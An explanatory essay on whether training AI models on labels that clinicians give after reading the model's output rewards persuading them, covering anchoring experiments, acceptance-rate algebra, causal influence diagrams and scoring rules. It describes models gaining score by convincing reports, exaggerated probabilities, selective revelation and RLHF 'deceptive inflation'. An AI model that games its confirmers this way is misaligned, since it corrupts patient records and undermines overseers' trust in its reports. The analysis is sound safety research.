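# Whether training on human-confirmed labels rewards persuading the person who confirms them

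## Scoring a prediction against the verdict of someone who has read it

Developers train and test machine-learning models by comparing the models' outputs with answers they treat as correct, many of which come from people. In the textbook arrangement, the person answers without having seen the model's output. In some workplaces, including hospitals, the person reads the model's answer first, and their verdict on it becomes the standard for scoring the model. The model can then score better by being right, and possibly also by being convincing. How much being convincing helps depends on how people collect the verdicts and what developers then do with them.

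Suppose a model takes a chest X-ray as input and outputs a finding ("pneumonia"), a probability (70 per cent) and a one-sentence explanation about a hazy patch at the base of the right lung. A clinician reads this output, looks at the image, and confirms or changes the finding. The hospital stores her decision as the label for that image, and the developer later uses these labels to score the model or train its successor. The model is the *predictor* and the clinician is the *confirmer*. The same terms apply to any model whose output a person reads before judging it.

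Hospitals have come fairly close to this arrangement. *Integrating AI into Radiology workflow* (2019) proposed a design in which radiologists edit a model's annotations in an image viewer and the system periodically sends the results to a training server, which updates the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists at the Mayo Clinic press "accept", "rework" or "reject" on the output of four algorithms. For three algorithms that outline structures in a scan, the team also keeps the human-corrected outlines, partly as data for future models. An outline is probably easier to check by eye than a diagnosis, but here too the person sees the model's answer before deciding what the correct one is.

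### Labels, scores and ways of training

A *label* is the answer that a developer attaches to an example and treats as correct, here "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for one X-ray. The label can be wrong about the patient. Medical writers call the standard behind it *ground truth*, which *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) defines as the best available way to establish the condition that a model assesses. The quality of that standard varies a lot. One surgical risk calculator is based on the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, which showed who had died or suffered a complication. A model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, had no such recorded event to check against, so its developers used the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. The X-ray label also depends on someone's reading of the image.

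A *score* is a number that measures how well an output matches its label. The simplest kind is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the labels are right, the average score over many X-rays is the model's accuracy. When the label comes from the confirmer, a match is an *acceptance*, meaning that her label agrees with the predictor's answer. The average is then an acceptance rate, even if the developer calls it accuracy.

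Probabilities need a different formula. A *proper scoring rule* gives an honest probability the best expected score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the formal definition and two standard examples, one logarithmic and one quadratic. In the most familiar version of the quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where pneumonia counts as 1 and its absence as 0. Suppose that 70 per cent of the X-rays that look like this one come from patients with pneumonia. A report of 70 per cent then has an average penalty of 0.21, while reports of 50 and 90 per cent each average 0.25, so shading the number in either direction worsens the expected score. This holds only if the forecast does not influence the outcome that goes into the formula, and Oesterheld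 and colleagues devote their paper to what happens when it does.

In *supervised learning*, the developer gives the model many inputs with their labels and adjusts its internal parameters until its outputs come close to the labels. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes this method with the assumption that the labels don't depend on the model's answers. That assumption usually holds in image recognition, but it may fail when a clinician reads the model's answer before giving the label.

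*Reinforcement learning* does not require a set of correct answers. The model produces an output and receives a number (the *reward*), and training makes outputs with high rewards more probable. The reward could be one point for each finding that the clinician accepts. Training would then reinforce an accepted finding in the same way whether the clinician accepted it because it was correct or because it was persuasively worded.

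Asking a person to rate every trial output would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate human ratings, then use its ratings in place of the person's. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe it as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. Developers tune large language models with a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides into two components. First, people compare answers to the same question, typically two at a time, and their choices are used to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward the answers that people preferred.

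RLHF cannot be done blind, because people rate the output itself. This is harmless when the developer wants to know what raters like, as with the tone of a letter, but it matters when they are answering a question of fact. When a clinician says which of two reports on the same X-ray she prefers, she is also, in effect, judging whether the patient has pneumonia.

### Three ways to obtain the label

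The developer could ask another clinician to read the X-ray without seeing the model's output. Her verdict is a *blind label*. She may well be wrong, and a model that trains on her labels may learn to reproduce her habitual mistakes. But her verdict on this image would have been the same if the model had output 95 per cent instead of 70, or had described the hazy patch better. A model can therefore raise its score against blind labels by predicting her errors but not by causing them.

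The US Food and Drug Administration asks for something similar when companies test detection software for radiology. Its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), uses the term "truthing process" for establishing whether a patient has the condition. This can be done with a biopsy, a follow-up examination, or the interpretation of reviewing clinicians. If clinicians do it, the agency wants them to be different people from those who take part in the main study of the device. Abou Mrad and colleagues make a stricter recommendation for AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. They say the clinicians who serve as the comparison should make their first ratings without seeing the judge's score or one another's ratings.

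Alternatively, the clinician sees "pneumonia, 70 per cent" and the explanation, then writes her own finding. This is one kind of *confirmed label*, which a person gives after seeing the prediction. She can still agree, disagree, give her own probability, or record something the model did not mention, such as a collapsed section of lung. Medical researchers worried about this order of events long before language models. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, use the term "diagnostic review bias" for the bias that can arise when the person interpreting the reference examination already knows the result of the test under study. A positive result may lead that person to search the reference images more carefully. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* add that where the reference takes subjective judgement,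 knowing the test result leads to an overestimate of the test's accuracy. Experiments have to measure how far people's labels move.

If the explanation leads the clinician to search more carefully and find a real patch that she would have missed, the confirmed label is better than the blind one. But the confirmed label still depends on the output, so persuading the clinician could also raise the score.

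In the simplest arrangement, the clinician presses a button to accept or reject the model's finding. If she accepts it, the finding becomes the label. If she rejects it, the label is the opposite finding when the question is yes-or-no, but for other questions the correct answer goes unrecorded. Accepting a finding of pneumonia also produces the same label whether she was certain, thought pneumonia slightly more likely than not, or barely looked at the image.

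Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used this kind of label to monitor two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts. Four readers at each site each reviewed 180 archived X-rays, in ten sessions over three months, and pressed "Accept" or "Reject" on the software's output. "Accept" meant that the reader agreed with every finding. "Reject" opened a menu of three reasons (incorrect input data, incorrect results, poor quality), none of which supplied a corrected finding. At one site the readers' agreement with the software rose over the sessions from about 70 per cent, while at the other it stayed flat. The readers might have learned when to trust the software, or the rise might equally be automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine over one's own judgement. Luis and colleagues accept that they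 cannot tell which, because the study had no ground truth, and with four readers per site the trend itself is not very reliable. A developer who has only readers' acceptances cannot tell either.

Pavlou and colleagues call the extreme case "incorporation bias", in which the test under study forms part of the standard for judging it. Their example is a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at those same images. A veterinary radiology study is a more literal instance, since it defined the correct reading as the majority opinion of a panel that included the AI. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on that study, objects that this is circular. A label confirmed with a bare "accept" is produced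 in much the same way, because the model drafts it and the clinician only decides whether to let it stand.

Confirmed labels are still attractive because clinicians produce them in the course of their work. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing AI results with radiologists' reports was a fairly common and relatively simple way to check the software. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry that makes this comparison across hospitals. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, language models extract the findings from each report, and the registry treats those findings as a "surrogate ground truth" for computing how often the AI and the report agree. When radiologists read the AI result before dictating their reports, the agreement rate measures how often they accepted that result.

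Keeping more information takes modest extra effort. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software for prostate biopsies, recommends that laboratories record the AI output, the final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output, and why. If the X-ray clinician wrote down a finding before opening the model's output, one person would supply both a blind label and a confirmed label for the same image, and researchers could measure the difference between them.

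### Changing a fact and changing its record

Research on forecasts that influence outcomes has mostly dealt with a different situation. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula they use for the readers' behaviour, a forecast of 30 per cent leads to a run with a probability of about 25 per cent. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are *fixed points*, meaning that each produces exactly the probability it states. Everitt and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a trusted system predicts that a company's stock will be worthless in a week, the prediction bankrupts the company, and the system earns full reward.

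In the stock example, the forecast changes the world and comes true, so anyone who investigates afterwards, by whatever method, will find a bankrupt company. In the X-ray example, a well-written explanation can change the database entry, but not whether the patient had pneumonia at the time of the scan. (The entry may lead to treatment, which does change the patient's later health, so the question has to be about that moment.) If a wrong explanation is convincing, the record will be false, but a later test could still expose the error.

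A scoring rule uses only the forecast and the recorded outcome, so mathematical results about bank runs also apply to confirmed labels, but a fixed point means something different there. If a 60 per cent forecast of a bank run is a fixed point, then 60 per cent is the true probability of a run once the newspaper has printed the forecast. If clinicians who see "pneumonia, 60 per cent" go on to record pneumonia in 60 per cent of those cases, that prediction is also a fixed point, even though the real share of patients with pneumonia might be 30 per cent.

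To remove the incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts, Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that is rewarded only in the counterfactual case where nobody reads its answer. For bank runs, this means keeping some forecasts secret, since each run happens once or not at all. X-rays don't require this secrecy because two clinicians can read the same one. One can use the model's output to treat the patient while the other, who has not seen the output, supplies the label.

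### Does persuasion pay, and does training act on it?

Two versions of the X-ray model could give the same finding and the same probability for every image and differ only in how well they write. They would be equally accurate and score the same against blind labels, but the better writer might score higher against confirmed labels. A *persuasion incentive* is this gain in training score from changing what the confirmer says while the accuracy of the answers stays the same.

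Whether the gain exists depends on the clinician. If she checks each image so thoroughly that the wording never affects her verdict, there is no gain, and if polished prose makes her suspicious, the better writer scores lower. Her *true acceptance rate* is how often she accepts correct findings, and her *false acceptance rate* is how often she accepts wrong ones. The gap between the two rates is her *discrimination*, her ability to tell correct findings from wrong ones. A good explanation could raise the true rate and lower the false one, which is what hospitals hope for when they ask for explanations. A merely convincing explanation could raise both rates, and both increases would raise a score that counts acceptances.

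A score that rewards persuasion makes a model more persuasive only if some procedure links the wording of outputs to the verdicts they received and uses that link to shape the next version of the model. This may not require retraining. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that, with AI judges, a team that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one already favours whatever the judge rewards. Supervised learning from stored labels looks quite different, because the clinician gave those verdicts before training began and the new model's outputs cannot change them. Everitt and colleagues argue that a supervised system, once in use, still acts as if its answers had no effect on the labels, whether or not they do.

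None of this requires the model to want anything. Everitt and colleagues call the reward of a trained system "a kind of fiction", because the system may no longer receive any reward once it is in use, but they keep the term because it helps to predict behaviour. Saying that the X-ray model has an "incentive" is likewise a way to predict what it will do. If training has made convincing explanations more probable because clinicians accepted them, the model will produce more of them, including on the X-rays where its finding is wrong.

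## How far seeing a prediction changes the label a person gives

A well-written X-ray report can raise the model's score only if it affects the clinician's label. Researchers measure this effect by giving the same items to two groups, one that sees a model's suggestions and one that doesn't, and comparing their labels. Most of the studies use text rather than medical images, and many of the participants are crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online.

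For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main set held 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five workers labelled each quote by ticking whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of the vaccine. A control group saw only the quotes. The other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, as a line of text, as the same line with a note that it came from AI, or as boxes already highlighted on the form. A theme became the crowd's label if at least three of the five workers ticked it.

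The blind crowd, which had not seen GPT-4's picks, chose 40 per cent of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. Crowds that had seen the picks chose 81 to 87 per cent of them, depending on the format. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 score of 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had read GPT-4's suggestions as text. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and superfluous labels. The score of a second model, Llama, rose from 0.44 against the blind labels to 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

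The shift also changed what the data seemed to show about New Yorkers. In the blind labels, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions, with 4 quotes out of 200. It had 19 in the labels from workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Nobody can say which count is more accurate, because the task has no answer key and the workers agreed only weakly to moderately with each other in a trial run. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had overlooked, so the experiment shows that the suggestions changed the labels but not that they made them worse.

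### Estimating the anchoring weight

The *anchoring weight*, w, expresses the size of such a shift as a number between 0 (the prediction has no effect) and 1 (the person adopts it completely):

confirmed label = (1 − w) × blind label + w × prediction

Suppose that clinicians who have not seen the model's output give an X-ray an average 40 per cent chance of pneumonia, and that clinicians who have seen "70 per cent" give it 55. They have moved half the distance, so w is 0.5. For labels that people either tick or leave blank, the prediction counts as 1 and the group's average is the share of the model's labels that it also chose. Rearranging gives:

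w = (exposed match rate − blind match rate) / (1 − blind match rate)

With the figures from Schroeder and colleagues, w is at least (0.81 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.68, and for the format with the highest match rate it is 0.78. People who saw the suggested themes accepted as labels roughly seven in ten of those that a crowd would have left out without seeing the suggestions.

That is the w of a crowd of five under majority vote, and one person's w may be much lower. If each worker ticks a suggested theme with a probability of 45 per cent when blind and 70 per cent when exposed, the individual w is about 0.45. A majority of five such workers, ticking independently, would choose the theme 41 per cent of the time when blind and 84 per cent when exposed, for a w of about 0.73. The voting rule also matters in the real data. If a label needs all five votes, the match rate rises with exposure from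 8 per cent to between 28 and 38 per cent, and w is only 0.22 to 0.33. So a developer can't use a panel's w to estimate how far one clinician's label moves.

The estimate also requires that the two groups be comparable and label the same items. Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *ROBOTO2*, report that expert reviewers who used a language model to assess the quality of clinical trials kept the model's answer 57.6 per cent of the time and replaced it otherwise. This acceptance rate gives no value for w, because the reviewers might have reached the same answers unaided in 57 per cent of cases or in 30. The team collected blind assessments, but of different trials, and left the measurement of anchoring to future work. When two reviewers independently used the system on the same 20 trial reports, their agreement was only fair to moderate, much as earlier studies had found for experienced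 reviewers. This suggests that anchoring was modest, since strong anchoring on the same suggestions should have made their answers agree more.

Even a careful estimate can miss part of the effect, because the match rate covers only labels that the model proposed, and people may also leave out things that the model left out. In the first stage of *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), two policy experts listed the topics in interview transcripts with the help of GPT-4's list, and two others did so without it. The assisted pair mostly merged and deleted GPT-4's topics and ended with 12, while the unassisted pair ended with 27. After all four conferred, their final list of 20 included five topics that GPT-4 had missed entirely, among them policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping.

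### Experts shift too, but unevenly

The second stage of the study by Choi and colleagues is closer to the X-ray case, because specialists judged a model's specific answers. The four experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs of new transcripts. Each expert labelled one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's labels already on the page, and each transcript went to one expert in each condition. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 100 per cent is perfect). Average agreement with GPT-4 was 43.9 per cent when experts worked alone and 71.5 per cent when they saw its labels. Using kappa instead of a match rate in the formula gives a rough w of 0.49.

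The average hides very different people:

| Expert | Agreement with GPT-4, alone | Agreement with GPT-4, with suggestions | Rough w | Words per minute, alone | Words per minute, with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 68.9% | 0.38 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 36.6% | 70.7% | 0.54 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 59.6% | 62.2% | 0.06 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 29.0% | 84.4% | 0.78 | interrupted | interrupted |

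Expert 3's labels barely moved toward the predictions, while expert 4's moved most of the way. The difference may come from the transcripts rather than the experts' character, because experts 2 and 4 shared one pair of transcripts and experts 1 and 3 shared the other. With only four people, the study supports little beyond the claim that experts' labels can shift a lot. None of these studies gave experts and crowdworkers the same task, so they don't measure how much expertise protects against this influence.

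### A study in which people seemed to check

Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*. They had 54 crowdworkers sort 79 customer messages to a phone company into 21 categories, using experts' labels as the answer key. One group worked unaided. Two others saw a model's five most probable categories, ranked, with bars showing its confidence. The model's top suggestion was right 44 per cent of the time for one of these groups and 59 per cent for the other.

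Unaided workers were right 72 per cent of the time, those with the weak model 79 per cent, and those with the stronger model 78 per cent. If people had simply copied the top suggestion, both assisted groups would have done worse than the unaided one, and the group with the weak model would have done worst. In a questionnaire afterwards, many participants said they had weighed the suggestions critically. Desmond and colleagues concluded that labelers had not relied too heavily on the model.

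When the top suggestion was wrong, workers accepted it 11 per cent of the time if it came from the weak model and 26 per cent if it came from the stronger one. Combined with the overall agreement figures, these rates imply that workers accepted right suggestions about equally often in both groups, at about 88 per cent with the weak model and 90 per cent with the stronger one. Workers were therefore worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones with the stronger model, where the gap between the two acceptance rates was roughly 64 percentage points, against 77 with the weak model. The two groups were still equally accurate because the stronger model was right more often, which made up for the extra errors workers accepted.

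Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weak model's confident errors made people wary, while the stronger model's more measured confidence encouraged trust. Whatever the reason, equal accuracy is poor evidence that people are checking equally well. The study doesn't allow an estimate of w either, because it does not report how often unaided workers picked the same wrong categories.

### Ambiguity, effort, pay and time

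Studies in which researchers plant the errors themselves make it easier to see why the shift differs so much between tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 participants ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that the researchers had prepared by hand but attributed to an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The study had no blind group, so w again can't be calculated. Participants accepted 18 per cent of figures with a spelling mistake such as confused digits, and about 23 per cent of figures copied from the wrong row or column. They accepted 69 per cent when spotting the error required understanding the accounting rules.

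A suggestion probably influences people most when they have no firm answer of their own. Participants could spot a wrong digit by looking at the table, but many didn't know enough accounting to spot a wrong reading of a rule. The large shift in the conversation study fits this, since the themes there were open to interpretation. A radiologist's anchoring weight would presumably be higher for a faint patch on the lung than for an obvious fracture.

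Rejecting a suggestion often takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this by requiring half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. Those participants made fewer corrections. They accepted more of both the wrong figures and the right ones, and their accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68 per cent against 66). Beck and colleagues call this tendency weak. Even so, a hospital that asks for a written reason with every rejection could see its software's acceptance rate rise without the software getting any better.

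Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than anything the researchers varied in the task. Beck and colleagues had surveyed some participants a week earlier, and those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Whether the AI got the first three tables all right or all wrong made no difference to how people treated the rest. Offering the most accurate tenth of participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 paid for the task, had no clear effect either. The bonus may have been too small or too difficult to win, or people may already have been doing their best on a task that was too hard for some of them.

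There is also a theoretical reason to expect accuracy bonuses to work poorly. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who can either submit the AI's answer unchanged or spend effort looking for a mistake. Effort raises the worker's earnings only when the AI is wrong. Suppose the worker earns R for each correct answer, the AI errs with probability p, effort e (between 0 and 1) is the chance of catching an error, and effort costs the worker e²/2. The worker does best by choosing e = R × p. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 2.5 per correct answer if the AI errs one time in five, and 50 if it errs one time in a hundred. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based on accuracy alone, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

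Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant known errors in a fixed share of tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. If one task in ten contains a planted error and catching it earns 5, the same worker chooses an effort of 0.5 however good the AI is. The scheme works only if workers can't recognise the planted errors without checking. Yin and colleagues tested it by simulation on existing datasets, assuming a relation between effort and accuracy, so how real annotators would respond is unknown.

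The time people spend on a label is a poor guide to how far a suggestion has swayed them. In the table above, expert 3 worked almost four times as fast with suggestions and moved least toward GPT-4. The crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggestions in the conversation study moved a long way but were no faster. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for the blind group, though they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the blind group and felt more confident in their answers. People can apparently read a suggestion, think about it and end up agreeing with it, so a minimum viewing time would not guarantee an independent label. A more direct safeguard is to collect the person's label first. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt* at the language-learning company Duolingo, citing findings by Choi and colleagues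 and Schroeder and colleagues.

### Why a shift does not establish an incentive

No researchers in these experiments trained a model on the shifted labels to see whether it became more persuasive. The study by Beck and colleagues used no model, and people still accepted wrong figures. Anchoring comes from how people respond to suggestions, and it can be strong even when no system benefits from it.

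A large w does not by itself mean that a model would gain by writing differently. If a clinician accepts a third of the findings she would otherwise have rejected, however they are worded, a clumsy report benefits as much as an eloquent one. When the prediction is a probability, the number itself can move the label, and the effect on the score then depends on the scoring formula. Training rewards persuasion only if acceptance varies with something in the output while accuracy stays the same. Much of the variation reported here comes from other sources, such as the participant's view of AI or the need to type a correction.

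The planted errors come closest to showing such a gain. Participants accepted figures that misapplied an accounting rule almost four times as often as misspelled figures, though both are equally wrong. A model rewarded for acceptance would get more reward from errors that take expertise to notice. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of error appeared in different tables. A proper test would show different people different wrong answers for the same table.

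## What the score rewards when the label depends on the output

Whether a model gains from swaying the clinician depends on how the developer turns labels into a score. For simple scores, a little algebra gives the size of the gain.

The X-ray model's output can match a clinician's label for three reasons. Both may be right about the patient. The model may have learned her habits. If she tends to mistake old scarring for pneumonia, a model that makes the same mistake will match her labels more often than an accurate one. Or the model's report may have changed which label she chose.

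The model's report can change the clinician's verdict only if she sees it, so blind labels rule out persuasion but not mistakes she and the model share. Sycophancy is mainly learning what a person already believes and saying it back, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a form of rater bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. With persuasion, the clinician's view moves toward the model's instead, but the stored label looks the same in both cases.

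### The path from output to score

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues use a diagram of the training setup to identify changes a model could gain from. One node stands for the model's decision (here its output), one for the score, and the rest for anything else that matters, such as the patient's condition or the clinician's label. Arrows run from causes to effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a model can gain from a change in a variable only if a chain of arrows still leads from that variable to the score after one deletes the arrows that bring the model no useful information. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that a decision can influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to that variable.

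With blind labels, the patient's condition affects the image, the image affects both the model's output and the clinician's label, and the output and label together determine the score. A different label could improve the score, but the diagram has no arrow from the output to the label, so the model can't influence the label. When the clinician reads the output before labeling, the diagram gains that arrow. The output then affects the score both directly, when the developer compares it with the label, and indirectly, by influencing the label.

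Everitt and colleagues draw much the same diagram for a question-answering system whose answers influence the events it predicts. They use a coin toss to apply the earlier idea of rewarding only unread answers. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads it and the system is rewarded for being right. Persuasion needs two arrows in the diagram, and each result of the toss removes one of them.

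A reward model adds a step between the human feedback and the score, but in Everitt and colleagues' diagram of this method, the feedback still depends on the behaviour of the model being trained.

These diagrams don't show whether there is a gain or how large it would be. The theorem proves only that some set of probabilities compatible with the arrows would produce an incentive. The arrow might represent a clinician who reads every report and is almost never swayed. Calculating the gain requires her acceptance rates.

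### When the clinician accepts or rejects

Suppose the model earns one point for each finding the clinician accepts. A share p of its findings are right, and she accepts a fraction a1 of those. The remaining 1 − p are wrong, and she accepts a fraction a0 of those. The expected score per finding is:

R = p × a1 + (1 − p) × a0

If accuracy rises by one percentage point and her behaviour stays the same, R rises by a1 − a0 points (her discrimination). R rises by 1 − p points if she becomes one point more likely to accept wrong findings, and by p points if she becomes one point more likely to accept right ones. An explanation that raises both acceptance rates by the same amount therefore raises R by that amount, however accurate the model is.

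If a model is right 80 per cent of the time, and a clinician accepts 95 per cent of its right findings and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, the score is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. The table compares three ways to raise the score, for this model and for one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy | Starting score | Accuracy up 5 points | False acceptance up 20 points | Both acceptance rates up 5 points |
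|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8400 | 0.8675 | 0.8800 | 0.8900 |
| 95% | 0.9225 | 0.9500 | 0.9325 | 0.9725 |

In the first row, the model's score rises more when false acceptance increases by 20 points than when accuracy increases by five, but the hospital's records end up with more errors. If the model has become more convincing, 13.6 per cent of the findings that the clinician accepts are wrong, against 6.9 per cent if it has become more accurate. With a false acceptance rate of 60 per cent, the model's accuracy could fall to about 69 per cent before its score dropped back to 0.84.

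Accuracy still raises the score more than false acceptance does here, by 0.55 per point compared with 0.20. Which one training raises will depend on how hard each is to increase, which the formula doesn't include. If the remaining errors involve faint patches on blurred images, training may be unable to improve accuracy, but making an explanation more confident only requires different wording.

When the model is right 95 per cent of the time, the order reverses. Twenty points of false acceptance now add only 0.01, a quarter of what they added before, because there are few wrong findings left to accept. But a model with that overall accuracy may be right on only 60 per cent of the faint patches, and there the same twenty points add 0.08. If training can adapt the wording to the case, persuasion raises the score most where the model is least reliable. The gain from raising both acceptance rates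 doesn't shrink as accuracy rises. Part of that gain is welcome, since the clinician also accepts more right findings, but an acceptance count doesn't separate it from the gain from accepting more wrong ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study an equivalent formula for imperfect automatic graders, such as the tests that decide whether a computer program works. They call a1 − a0 Youden's index, its name in statistics. In their mathematical model, training drives wrong answers toward zero as long as the index is positive, and a poor grader only slows this down. If the index is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They saw the predicted change at an index of zero when they trained a small language model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards. The clinician's index is 0.55, so by this reasoning the X-ray model should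 still end up accurate.

Rad and colleagues assume fixed acceptance rates, which rules out persuasion, but note that the rates may drift in practice as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger are more harmful and can make its real performance stall or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) produced slow learning, stalling and collapse from different patterns of grader error, and neither the overall error rate nor Youden's index reliably predicted which would occur. Although a clinician differs from an automatic grader, it also matters whether her mistakes depend on anything the model writes.

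### Would careful clinicians remove the problem?

If a hospital employs clinicians who check more carefully, the score rewards accuracy more, but it rewards a given rise in false acceptance as much as before. Suppose the clinician now accepts only 10 per cent of wrong findings, still accepts 95 per cent of right ones, and works with the model that is right 80 per cent of the time. The score falls to 0.78. Raising accuracy by five percentage points now adds 0.0425, up from 0.0275. Raising false acceptance by twenty points still adds 0.04, because that gain depends only on how often the model is wrong.

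The confirmer's care fully protects the score only if it also makes her hard to persuade. A low false acceptance rate doesn't guarantee this. She might reject 90 per cent of wrong findings when the reports are terse but only 70 per cent when they are fluent, in which case the score would reward fluency.

Flawless reasoning doesn't fully protect the person confirming the label when the model controls what she learns. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in which a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal and a receiver acts on what she can infer. The sender often does better by revealing part of the truth than all of it.

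Suppose the model makes 100 findings. It is right on 57 of 60 clear images and on 22 of 40 unclear ones. The clinician sees only the reports, and she accepts any finding that is at least 85 per cent likely to be right. If the reports show which images were unclear, she accepts only the 60 findings on clear images. Now suppose the reports for 20 of the unclear images, with 11 right findings among them, read just like the reports for clear ones. This mixed group of 80 contains 68 right findings, or exactly 85 per cent, so she accepts all 80. Her reasoning is sound, and she may even know how the reports are written, but she has accepted 12 wrong findings instead of 3. Information of her own, such as a good look at the image, would protect her.

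*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result for RLHF when raters see only part of what a system did. Suppose one way of behaving is the best possible for the raters' approval but not for the true goal, and another is best for the true goal but not for approval. Compared with the second, the first must show at least one of two faults: "deceptive inflation", in which the system makes its performance look better than it was, or "overjustification", in which it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression. In the X-ray case, inflation would roughly correspond to a higher false acceptance rate, and overjustification to effort spent on getting correct findings accepted.

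Another response is to help the confirmer. In debate, a 2018 proposal that Everitt and colleagues also diagram, two systems argue for different answers, and the one that convinces the user earns the reward. Persuasion is the stated aim, and each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Everitt and colleagues consider debate a powerful way to find flaws in an answer, but add that it doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

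### When the model states a probability

A score that counts acceptances rewards persuasion fairly openly. One might hope for better from a proper scoring rule, but its guarantee of honesty lapses when the forecast influences the label. Let q be how often clinicians who haven't seen the output would label such an image "pneumonia", r the probability that the model states, and w the anchoring weight. The earlier formula for w gives the share of confirmed labels that say "pneumonia":

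f = (1 − w) × q + w × r

Under the quadratic rule, the average penalty is f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r². Substituting the expression for f and collecting terms gives:

(1 − 2w)r² − (2(1 − w)q − w)r + (1 − w)q

For w below one half, this is a U-shaped curve in r, and its lowest point is the best report:

r = (2(1 − w)q − w) / (2 − 4w)

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the best report is whichever of those is closer. When w is one half or more, there is no U, and the best report is 1 when q is above one half and 0 when q is below one half.

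With q = 0.70 and w = 0.30, the formula gives 0.85. If 70 per cent of blind clinicians would find pneumonia, the model scores best by reporting 85 per cent, and 74.5 per cent of clinicians find pneumonia after reading that report. If 30 per cent of blind clinicians would find it, the best report is 15 per cent. As long as w is below one half, the model gains from exaggerating unless q is exactly 50 per cent. The table keeps q at 0.70, where an honest report has an average penalty of 0.210 whatever the value of w.

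| Anchoring weight w | Best report | Labels that say "pneumonia" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 0.20 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.207 |
| 0.30 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |
| 0.375 | 100% | 81.3% | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 85% | 0.150 |

Exaggeration lowers the total penalty, which has two parts. One is (r − f)², the squared gap between the stated probability and the label frequency. The other is f(1 − f), which is large when the labels are split and zero when they all agree. When the model states 85 per cent, the gap adds about 0.011 to the penalty, but the more one-sided labels reduce it by 0.020.

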